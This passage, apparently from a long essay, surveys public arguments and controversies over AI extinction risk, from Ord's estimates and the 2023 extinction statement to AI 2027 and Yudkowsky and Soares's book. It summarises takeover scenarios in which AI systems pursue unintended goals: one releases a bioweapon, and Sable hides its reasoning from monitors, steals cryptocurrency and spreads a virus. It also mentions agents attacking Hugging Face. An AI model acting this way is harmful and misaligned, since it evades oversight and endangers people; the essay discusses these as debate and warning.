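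That answers Brooks but doesn't fully answer Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who replied to Russell in the *New York Times*. Her *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019) discusses his example of a climate-control system that lowers carbon dioxide by eliminating people. Mitchell argued that nobody could simply insert such a goal into a generally intelligent machine, because its goals would develop with the rest of its intelligence, within human culture, and be tempered by common sense. If she is right, a machine can't combine general intelligence with a goal like that. Mitchell admitted that she couldn't prove this. Russell couldn't prove the opposite for generally intelligent machines either, since the car in his example has only the goals its makers gave it.

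David Leslie, an ethicist who reviewed the book for *Nature*, similarly complained that Russell had reduced intelligence to skill at achieving goals and then nearly admitted that this wasn't enough. Leslie thought the real control problem was to rein in the "triumphalist creators" of AI.

### Nine questions in Vox

Kelsey Piper wrote *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (2018) for news readers who might never open a book about AI. Vox published it in a section inspired by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. The article opens with warnings from Hawking and Musk, followed by "Wait, what?", the reader's likely reaction.

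The rest is a list of nine questions and answers. The first is "What is AI?", because Piper thought people talked past each other by using the word for so many things. Later questions include why we couldn't just shut off a dangerous system. The format suits sceptics, who can go straight to the question that bothers them and see that it's reasonable to ask. But the writer chooses the questions, and readers can't follow up on an answer that doesn't satisfy them.

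In Piper's main scenario, an AI has the goal of estimating a number as confidently as possible. It works out that it could use all the world's computers if humans were gone, so it releases a biological weapon. Like the paperclip story, the scenario shows how a harmless goal could lead to extinction, but it leaves out how the system would obtain the weapon. Piper also acknowledged sceptics, some of whom feared that too much hype about AI's power might kill the field. That objection also applies to alarming articles in the general press.

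### Ord's odds

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who had helped to found effective altruism, put AI in a list of other disasters. He wrote *The Precipice* (2020) for general readers who cared about humanity's long-term future, and it came out just as Covid-19 was making talk of global catastrophe less abstract. By the time readers reach AI, they have already considered asteroids, nuclear war and climate change. Ord then gave his own estimate of the chance that each would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. They include:

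| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| AI that is not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 |
| All causes together | 1 in 6 |

A numerical estimate lets readers compare dangers and makes the writer's opinion easy to dispute. Ord put the risk of catastrophe from AI at one in ten. He started from a roughly even chance that machines would outperform people at almost every task within the century, so his figure implies about a one in five chance of catastrophe if they do. He warned that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

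Listing the estimates together obscures how much their evidence differs. Astronomers can base the odds of an asteroid impact on craters and surveys of the sky, but the odds for AI are mostly Ord's own careful judgment, and people tend to repeat the number without the warning that came with it. The book also covers so many dangers that it has little room to explain how an AI would take over. Émile Torres, a philosopher who had once shared Ord's outlook, attacked its moral basis in 2021, arguing that giving so much weight to the vast number of possible future people could make the suffering of people alive today seem unimportant.

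### A weapon instead of a superintelligence

The short film *Slaughterbots*, which Russell made with the Future of Life Institute, came out in November 2017 and doesn't mention superintelligence. In it, a company boss on a stage shows off a tiny drone that finds a person by itself and kills with a small explosive charge. Swarms of the drones then massacre politicians and students. The film was part of a campaign to ban autonomous weapons and was meant for the public and diplomats. Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that he wrote a one-page outline and the production company came up with the product launch. Viewers know product launches well, so the film needs very little explanation.

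Paul Scharre, a weapons expert at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), objected that good production hid the film's "leaps of logic", according to CNAS (2017). The film's defenders answered him point by point. In a second article, which CNAS (2018) summarised, he wrote that people who agreed about what was technically feasible could still disagree about how governments and armies would react. When the Future of Life Institute released a sequel in 2021, it acknowledged that some critics had called the first film unrealistic, Jones (2021) reported in *Special Newsletter*.

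The film is also limited as an introduction to catastrophic AI risk because its drones do exactly what their owners want. It shows the danger of bad people using machines they control. A viewer could find it completely convincing and still see no reason to fear a machine that nobody can control.

### Guilt by association

The British journalist Tom Chivers wrote about the people who worried about AI in *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019). His subjects were the rationalists, a loose community that grew up around blogs such as LessWrong and Slate Star Codex and tries to reason more clearly. The title comes from Yudkowsky's remark that an AI would neither hate nor love you, but could use your atoms for something else. Near the beginning, one rationalist tells Chivers that he doesn't expect Chivers's children to die of old age. Chivers spends much of the book trying to decide whether to believe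 this or dismiss the group as a doomsday cult.

In his *Book Review*, Scott Aaronson called Chivers's book nearly the only study by an outsider that asks whether the rationalists' ideas are true, not just whether they are odd or offensive. Aaronson, a computer scientist in Texas, appears in the book as a member of the community, so he was not a neutral reviewer. He expected critics to say that Chivers was too sympathetic to write about the rationalists with detachment. He replied that Chivers constantly challenged the people he met, sometimes with points that would refute their worldview if correct.

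Chivers also explains how the community got a bad reputation for reasons unrelated to AI. Its forums let people argue for almost anything as long as they were polite, so they attracted misogynists and white nationalists whom other sites would have banned. Outsiders began to associate the other members with them. It also hurt the community's reputation that its members were mostly male and fairly well off. Aaronson answered that leading rationalists had condemned Donald Trump and that many members favoured open borders. Critics could still reply that a community is partly responsible for whom it tolerates.

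In late 2014 Aaronson became a target himself after writing on his blog about how frightened he had been of approaching women when he was young. Some feminist bloggers read the comment as entitlement, and Alexander defended him at length. Aaronson had previously found the rationalists cultish and thought their fear of AI distracted from climate change. He later listed the row among his reasons for moving closer to them, along with progress in machine learning and better research. He admitted that the row was not evidence about how likely a dangerous AI was, and a commenter on his review objected that being treated badly by outsiders was a poor reason to join an intellectual movement.

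In a February 2021 profile, the *New York Times* linked Alexander indirectly to claims about race and IQ by writing that he had aligned himself with Charles Murray, a political scientist known for proposing a link between the two. Alexander protested that he had agreed with Murray about poverty, in a post that had nothing to do with race. The cult charge lasted too. Mitchell wrote in 2022 that to many outsiders AI alignment "looks something like a religion", with revered leaders and unquestioned doctrine, as Mind Matters' *Santa Fe Prof Dissects End-of-World Super-AI Claims* (2022) reported. Aaronson had tried to answer that charge by arguing that Alexander's constant doubts and self-mockery made him a very poor cult leader.

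Effective altruism connected the worry to a wider network and to funding. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement, gave over $5.5 million to start Russell's research centre, according to the Future of Life Institute, which had paid for *Slaughterbots*. The EA Handbook (2020) included Piper's explainer in its reading on AI. Many of the people behind these works shared funders or friends, so a reader might have wrongly counted the works as independent warnings. These ties are a fair reason to give their agreement less weight. They don't show that anyone paid Russell to worry, since he had voiced his concern publicly in 2014, before the grant.

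The association became much more damaging in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was effective altruism's most famous donor, and his foundation had funded work on AI safety. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Researchers who had taken his foundation's money in good faith had to explain their connection to him, and some lost grants they were counting on.

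## The warnings of 2023 and the charge of hype

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, the month FTX collapsed. Earlier writers had relied on wish-granting devices and paperclip factories to make readers imagine a capable machine. Within months of the release, millions of people were typing questions to one. ChatGPT still made up references and gave users no obvious reason to expect extinction, but the first step of the argument, that machines may come to surpass humans, now seemed less far-fetched.

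### Ten weeks in spring

On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers soon signed, including Musk, Bengio and Russell, and the total later passed 30,000. Roose (2023) pointed out in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that few of the signatories came from the leading laboratories, the only places that could pause. Researchers who were worried about AI but thought a pause unworkable also had a reason not to sign.

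Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *Time* magazine on 29 March he called for an indefinite worldwide halt, and said governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated the halt. He wrote that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

A reporter quoted that phrase to Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, and asked whether it was "crazy" to worry about it. *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023) reports that she couldn't suppress her laughter. Part of a press secretary's job is to know what a government can be seen to take seriously, so her laughter is a fair indication of where the Overton window was that spring, even though she is no authority on AI. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met President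 Biden and Vice President Harris to discuss AI regulation.

Krueger replied in print that the worry was, unfortunately, not crazy. He thought researchers had dismissed it mainly for cultural and historical reasons. Several waves of excitement about AI had come to nothing, so by 2012 most of the field had stopped asking what would happen if it replicated human intelligence, and had turned to narrower tasks such as driving. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers assumed they were ignorant.

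### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

In early May, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI. He added that Google had behaved responsibly. His lectures had alarmed Krueger a decade earlier, but Hinton said he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so.

His reason was partly technical. He had spent decades trying to make artificial neural networks more like the brain because he assumed the brain was better at learning. But GPT-4 seemed to contain far more knowledge than any one person has, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, which suggested to him that its way of learning might be better. Thousands of identical copies of a digital network can also train on different data and share what each learns with all the others, while people have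 to teach each other slowly, in words.

Bengio's change was more gradual. He had gone from saying that worried people read too much science fiction to accepting that a few researchers should work on the problem, and in 2023 he signed the pause letter and began to warn the public himself. He too said he had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries. That summer he gave another reason, writing that it is painful for an AI researcher to accept the danger because it means questioning the value of one's own work. Krueger had suspected neural network researchers of such a motive, and Bengio was now describing it in himself.

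Both men were confessing, as Bill Joy had in 2000, but they had done much more to create the technology they now feared. People tend to believe a speaker who admits an embarrassing mistake. But Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for the same line of research, was not alarmed by the same chatbots, so expertise alone did not lead to their conclusion.

Some earlier critics of the industry were unimpressed. Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, left the company in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models, and says Google fired her. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise protests at Google and now ran the messaging service Signal, complained that Hinton had not stood up for people like Gebru, who took their risks much earlier in their careers. By 2023 Hinton was in his mid-seventies and had little to lose professionally.

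### Twenty-two words

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement signed by more than 350 people. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other society-wide dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement came two months after the pause letter, and Goudarzi (2023) introduced it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as "yet another warning". Krueger, who called 2023 a "watershed moment", told the Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated the statement, but he did not describe how. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, explained its design to reporters.

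Hendrycks told Roose that the organisers had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because it would dilute the message. The Columbia Journalism Review wrote, less charitably, that the signatories kept to 22 words because they didn't necessarily agree on what the threat was or how to stop it. By leaving out policy, the organisers got signatures from people who would have disagreed about a pause. But the signatories had also promised nothing, so a chief executive could sign and go on training larger models.

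The sentence doesn't explain how AI could cause extinction either. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, a professor of AI said that such wording was bound to cause alarm and that its writers should be more specific. He had met many of the signatories and considered them among the most reputable scientists in the field, which made the lack of explanation more puzzling. Naming a mechanism would have given critics something specific to criticise and driven off signatories who favoured a different one, but leaving it out let people sign the same words and mean different things. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed, saw the headlines, and wrote within days that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had meant that it was a serious risk, as pandemics and nuclear war are, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many people feared extinction.

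The comparison to pandemics and nuclear war let the organisers show how large the danger was without describing it. Readers had just lived through Covid-19, and governments already had officials, budgets and treaties for both dangers. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks said that pandemics had not been on the public's radar before Covid, and that people needed the kind of conversations nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb. One weakness of the comparison is that pandemics and nuclear weapons have already killed many people, while an AI catastrophe is a forecast. The statement does not mention climate change, although climate scientists signed it. Whatever the reason, the omission avoided a subject that divides American voters.

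The list of signatories was the most carefully built part of the statement. It included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies were competing with one another. Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did professors from Chinese universities, a former president of Estonia, and the people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI and on deep learning. In 2015 sceptics had answered Hawking and Musk by saying that real AI researchers knew better. After this list they could no longer say so without qualification, though they could still cite LeCun, and Meta, whose leaders did not sign.

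The executives' names also caused the most trouble. Academics and scientists from other fields had signed too, but headline writers focused on the executives, as in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). A reader who saw only the headline would have thought the industry was warning about itself, and might well have suspected a commercial motive.

### Why names worked where arguments had not

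DW noticed that the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was more than twice as long as the statement itself. In the preamble, the organisers wrote that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. They wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared these concerns. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

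A researcher who read Bostrom at home and found him persuasive still didn't know whether her head of department was worried, or how he would react if she said she was. A published list with famous names on it could show her whether he was worried, and because he had probably seen it too, it made the subject much easier to raise. Hendrycks, who called the statement a "coming-out", told Roose that there was a "very common misconception", even within the field, that there were only "a handful of doomers", when many people voiced concern in private. Psychologists call this kind of misconception pluralistic ignorance.

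The way the organisers gathered names probably helped. They first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It reached the large laboratories later, and some employees there signed. In the example of the ten researchers with different thresholds, somebody has to speak alone before anyone else will. Here, a cautious employee could join a list that already included Hinton, and their name would become public on the same day as hundreds of others.

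Connor Leahy, who ran a small AI company in London, said the statement showed it was "common knowledge" that "the threats from AI are real" (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, ABC Australia). But the list of signatories could only make it common knowledge that many experts were worried. They might all have been wrong, and some had presumably been influenced by the names already on the list.

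The organisers said they hoped to bring extinction "further into the Overton window". In a later comment on their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, one signatory judged that they had succeeded. He wrote that ChatGPT had made it acceptable to say that AI could be very capable, and that the statement had done the same for the risk of extinction. When he spoke to officials or business leaders, he almost always showed a slide with the text and some of the names. As a signatory he was not neutral, and the release of GPT-4 and Hinton's departure had also helped. But in September von der Leyen repeated the statement to the European Parliament, where probably no one had quoted earlier blog posts about AI risk.

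### "Self-serving hype"

On the day the statement appeared, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute founded by Gebru, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the executives to a man who shouts "hold me back!" before a fight he has no intention of starting. AIwire (2023) reported that the linguist Emily Bender called the list of signatories a "wall of shame".

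These critics had good reasons for suspicion. A machine that might end civilisation must be extraordinarily powerful, so the warning makes the product look impressive to investors. It also suggests that only the people who built the machine understand it well enough to control it. Altman supported requiring companies that build the largest models to get a government licence, which a rich company can afford far more easily than a new competitor can. Whittaker said that a "ghost story" was being used to hijack attention from the problem regulators needed to solve, which she saw as the power of the companies.

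Kayser-Bril (2026) developed the charge most fully in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the German watchdog AlgorithmWatch. He begins with the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies found a better tactic, which is to talk about a future catastrophe that makes existing harms look small. In early 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. Executives such as Musk then called for a moratorium, which none of them observed. Von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and almost immediately afterwards praised the industry's "voluntary rules". Kayser-Bril says that she later pushed to weaken much of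 the Act.

Kayser-Bril wrongly attributes the May statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They signed it, but a non-profit published it and Krueger says that he initiated it. Most of the signatories were academics who weren't selling a chatbot. Kayser-Bril doesn't claim that the chief executives planned the story, and thinks it more likely that they saw how well it worked and pushed ahead with it.

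Krueger told the Canadian committee that the idea that the warnings were a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", in remarks published by openparliament.ca. People had voiced these fears for decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, but thought they were mostly frightened of what they were a few years from building and were hoping someone would step in and stop the race. The philosophical paper *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation of why investment and alarm rose together: ChatGPT attracted the money, and the faster development that followed made more people worry.

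Critics ask why anyone who believed the warning would keep building AI. Krueger had given a possible answer in April 2023, when he wrote that many people might deploy a system that had a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful and a 1% chance of killing everyone. Someone who did this would be reckless, but their warning would be sincere. Kayser-Bril observes that even the nuclear industry always played down its risks, and he takes this as a sign that the AI companies' trick is new. The contrast could equally be a sign that the warnings aren't marketing, since companies rarely promote a product by saying it may kill their customers.

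The argument is too old for the companies to have invented it, but both sides mostly agree that they benefit from it. The executives' signatures are poor evidence of sincerity, because they gave up so little by signing. The suspicion has lasted. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he felt the need to say "This is not a marketing stunt", according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*.

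### Attention to present harms

The second criticism, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, is that talk of extinction takes limited attention, grants and parliamentary time away from present harms. If legislators spend a hearing on extinction, they can't spend it on a man the police arrested because of a faulty face-recognition match. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) recounts that the historian David Brock called such fears "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have instead of the real agonies of the present. Hendrycks replied that it would be reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them.

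For two years, people on both sides argued, usually without evidence, about whether worry about existential risk from AI crowded out worry about its immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with three online experiments in 2024 on 10,800 people, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 3,000 split equally between the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

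One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style constant. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows the average change in ratings among people who read the extinction headlines, compared with the control group.

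| What people rated | Scale | First measured | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (first experiment) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (first experiment) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (second experiment) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (second experiment) | +0.11 |

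The headlines moved people's view of existential harm by about 6% of the length of the scale. If they had distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. People's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, and of the likelihood that it would, did not fall in any of these results. Perceived impact fell by 0.42 in the second experiment, but the fall did not reappear in the third. After the researchers corrected for testing 69 hypotheses, some of which would look significant by chance, the P value for that fall was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The only change in ratings of immediate harm that held up after correction was a rise of 0.18, which goes against the distraction hypothesis. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

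The researchers had no obvious wish to help the people warning about AI. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post that welcomed the result, complains that Hoes announced it with a dismissive reference to "sci-fi doom".

People can rate every risk as worrying, though, while legislatures, funders and newsrooms, which the critics were mostly talking about, have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against the idea that individuals are simply distracted, but says they leave open the effects on funding and regulators' attention. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines, with no later follow-up reported, so they can't show the effects of years of such coverage. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about support for a petition and for AI policies, which would have been closer to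 politics, but their short article concentrates on the three ratings. Hoes put the conclusion carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that talk of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

Institutions' priorities in 2023 were mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In August, the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, more per year than its previous grant. But at the international AI safety summit Britain held in November, three of the four round tables on risks covered subjects connected with existential risk. The organisers said existing bodies were better placed to handle the other harms. Nobody can say how institutions would have spent their money and time without the extinction warnings.

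### Earlier apocalypses

Other sceptics had heard similar warnings before. In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, the writer recalled hiding under a school desk in case of a Soviet attack and not expecting to reach his tenth birthday. Later, Carl Sagan and other famous scientists endorsed the theory that a nuclear war would cause a winter nobody could survive. He then heard that climate change would kill everyone within ten years and, ten years later, that it would do so within twenty. He wrote that he had learned to tell danger from "apocalyptic rhetoric", and that distinguished scientists had produced plenty of that rhetoric.

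AI has its own record of failed forecasts, including Good's. OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it in full that November, and no disaster followed. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, notes that the warnings of 2023 still rested on Good and Bostrom's chain of reasoning. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* argues that only the panic was out of control, and blames the press, because stories about a psychopathic chatbot sell more papers than stories about a mediocre one. People who have seen many such alarms come to nothing are sensible to expect the same of the next one.

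Defenders reply that we would see only failed predictions of human extinction whether or not such predictions were usually foolish, because nobody would be here to count one that came true. Several of the supposed failures are also not failures. Nuclear war remains possible, and people repaired the ozone layer because they listened to the warning. Krueger adds that no safe experiment could settle whether an AI would kill everyone, so anyone waiting for that kind of proof will never get it.

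*Big bang, low bar* relies on a principle of risk management: the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. A one in a thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive is equivalent, on average, to eight million deaths. That is a good reason not to dismiss the danger just because earlier alarms were false. But anyone could invent horrible scenarios and demand attention for each, so the principle only helps once the argument that AI is dangerous gives readers a separate reason to believe the chance is as high as one in a thousand.

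The writer in The American Conservative did return to the subject. He asked an AI how it might cause human extinction, found several of its answers "scarily plausible", and said he was becoming less sceptical. By 2026 sceptics also had to account for real incidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face that summer. Nobody died, but it became harder to claim that AI systems misbehaved only in fiction.

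### From crank to salesman

Before 2023, critics usually said that people who feared AI didn't understand it, and called them internet crackpots or said they had read too much science fiction. Nobody could credibly say that of Hinton, so critics turned to his fellow signatories' motives and accused them of lying about AI to sell it.

Critics had compared the fear of AI to religion since "the rapture of the geeks", and this charge also became more common. According to *Big bang, low bar*, a July 2023 *Washington Post* article about students at Stanford quoted critics who said the claims "sound closer to a religion than research". The charges of religion and hype don't fit the same person, because the first implies sincere belief and the second doesn't, but a critic can apply the first to the students and the second to their future employers. Schneier on Security connected the fear with the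 opinions of its rich supporters, including Musk's wish to populate Mars and a "widely believed" story that Jaan Tallinn, who funds research on AI safety, had made light of climate change.

People used the word "doomer" for all of them. Techdirt used it with contempt, while Krueger later titled his memoir *Diary of a "Doomer"*.

For employees of AI companies, the charge of hype was harder to answer than the older charge of being a crank. A student whom colleagues took for a crank could win some respect by publishing good research, as Krueger did. Better credentials don't help against the charge of hype, because a senior scientist at an AI company has more shares and more reason to talk up the product. One of the few convincing answers is to give up the job and the shares, as some employees later did.

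## A scenario and a blunt book, 2025

The 22-word statement of 2023 did not say how AI could kill everyone or what anyone should do about it. Two popular works of 2025 tried to explain. *AI 2027*, a free online story published in April, follows the approach of superintelligence month by month and includes supporting forecasts. It hedges a good deal and calls for no particular policy. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a short book published in September, gives no date, hardly hedges, and calls for a worldwide halt.

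### A takeover with dates

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, began with the charge critics had been making since 2023. Readers might be tempted to dismiss all this as hype, they wrote, but "it is not just hype". Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI until he broke with the company in 2024, and he founded a non-profit, the AI Futures Project, to produce the scenario. The team included Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster, and Scott Alexander, who had listed worried AI researchers on his blog in 2015. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander summarised what they expected:

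1. In 2025 and 2026, AI agents gradually improve.
2. In 2027, coding agents get good enough to speed up AI research itself. AI passes the human level in the middle of the year.
3. The US government draws the AI companies closer. China steals the leading American model, and both countries cut corners on safety to stay ahead.
4. Superintelligence arrives in early 2028, and machines run most of the economy by about 2029.
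5. If the AI is misaligned, it could move against humans as early as 2030, once it can survive without them. If it is aligned, a few dozen technology bosses and American officials end up with most of the power.

The scenario puts dates on Good's intelligence explosion. It feels new because of its setting, a fictional company called OpenBrain that trains one model after another. When the staff find that one of these models, Agent-4, is misaligned, a committee has to decide what to do, and the story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. Alexander said he joined because the team had found a way to write about superintelligence that didn't sound like bad science fiction. He wanted everything to seem eerily normal.

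*AI 2027* also explains the technology as the story proceeds. One passage says that early in training an AI has reflexes rather than goals, so when it sees "Pleased to meet" it outputs "you". Later training gives it something like drives, such as a drive to understand its tasks clearly. This shows the reader how an AI could come to want something its makers didn't intend, before an AI in the story does.

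Kokotajlo's main credential was a 2021 blog post predicting the next five years of AI. Alexander wrote that "he got it all right", but also listed exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not in 2024 as Kokotajlo had predicted. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he expected, and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted never came. One good forecast is some evidence of skill, but many people make predictions about AI, and readers mostly hear about the ones who did well.

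### The likeliest story is still unlikely

AI 2027 has an earlier date in its title than its team expected. While they were working on the scenario, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028, and others on the team had later dates. They kept 2027 because it was still the year he thought most likely, and because it would have been "annoying to change". Alexander suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile case, meaning that events would move more slowly in about four out of five possible futures.

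In a round-up of reactions to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project discussed an alternative version by a reader called Yitzi, in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion until the next decade. The team agreed that this could happen. If three such shocks each had a 30% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But a writer who picks the most likely event at every step would leave out all three, because each is unlikely on its own. Every detail added to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as written.

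Steve Newman attacked the speed. The team had estimated that getting to superintelligence would take about a hundred years without help from AI, and about one year with it. Newman called this a bet against Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a process gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

p is the share of the work that speeds up, and s is how many times faster it gets. If AI does 90% of the research a thousand times faster and the other 10% stays as slow as before, the project goes only about ten times faster. For the project to go a hundred times faster, at least 99% of the work has to speed up. Ryan Greenblatt replied, with the team's endorsement, that by this point in the story the AIs are better than the best people at every part of the research, so no slow human part remains. He accepted that a shortage of computing power for experiments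 could still be a serious bottleneck.

Peter Johnson found a more embarrassing problem in one of the supporting forecasts, which assumed such a steep trend that its result barely depended on where it started. Even starting from "a sloth with an abacus", it would predict human-level AI within a few years. The team admitted that this forecast was "quick-and-dirty" and said it had relied more on another. The supporting research gave the story much of its authority, and probably few visitors could have found the flaw themselves.

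The team also invited sceptics to bet against it. One accepted bet pays $100 to whoever is right about whether AI becomes a superhuman coder by the end of 2028. The stake is too small to be much of a costly signal, but the bet commits the writers to a date by which they could be proved wrong.

### Who read it, and what they took from it

According to the AI Futures Project, almost a million people visited the scenario's webpage in the first few weeks, and 166,000 watched the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interview Kokotajlo and Alexander. Nobody knows how many of the webpage's visitors finished the scenario. Video versions had millions of views, says 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism. Kokotajlo appeared with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and on *New York Times* podcasts, including *Interesting Times*, where the columnist Ross Douthat introduced him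 as "herald of the apocalypse". The scenario's writers had worked hard to make it sound normal, but it still attracted the old comparison with religion.

Vice President J. D. Vance told Douthat that he had read AI 2027. Asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and "enslave" Americans with its AI. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* complains that people broadly took the scenario as a warning about competition with China instead of one about unsafe AI. The plot invites that reading, since China steals the best American model. But in the story the race makes both countries careless, so a politician who read it and decided to race harder would have drawn nearly the opposite lesson.

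### Gods, a chatbot and Sable

Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, the president of his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They claim that if anyone, anywhere, builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, every person on Earth will die. MIRI (2025) repeated their insistence that this is not hyperbole. The claim is conditional, but people remember the "everyone dies" in the title.

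In the first of the book's three parts, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they expect disaster, using parables to introduce the ideas. In one, gods play a board game in which each sponsors a kind of living thing. The god of the early humans says he is winning because of their brains. The other gods are baffled, since his creatures have no claws or poison, and the redwood-god can't see which organ will make the rocket fuel when they fly to the Moon. Readers can laugh at the redwood-god's mistake and then recognize it in their own question about how a computer with no hands could hurt anyone.

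Their main comparison is between AI training and evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who reproduced, yet people now use contraception and join monasteries. They argue that engineers who train an AI towards one target may similarly get a machine that wants something else. They say engineers grow an AI rather than craft it, because nobody writes its motives line by line. They imagine a chatbot called Mink that a company trains to keep users talking. In the simplest version, Mink becomes superintelligent and puts people in cages, where they must chat all day and sound delighted. In a slightly more complicated version, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills everyone, though it doesn't hate anyone in either version.

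The second part tells an invented story of an AI takeover. A company runs an AI called Sable on all its chips at once to see whether it can solve hard mathematics problems. Sable learns to think in ways its monitors don't recognise, and smuggles its plans into the version the company sells to the public. Copies of it steal cryptocurrency, rent computers, and release a virus that feels like a light cold but later causes cancer. People desperate for cures give Sable more and more computing power until it no longer needs them. Yudkowsky and Soares say repeatedly that this is only an example, and that a real superintelligence would think of something better.

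In the last part they call for a treaty to stop AI progress everywhere. Countries would monitor specialised AI chips, and nobody could own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international supervision. If a country built a forbidden data centre, the others should be willing to bomb it, even under threat of nuclear war. Alexander thought arms control always works roughly this way, but he also thought the pair had spelled it out so prominently that hostile critics could talk about little else.

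### A bestseller that lost money

The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI reported no sales figure, but said that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned. MIRI's fundraiser that December raised just over $1.8 million from donors and $1.6 million in matching funds, against a target of $6 million.

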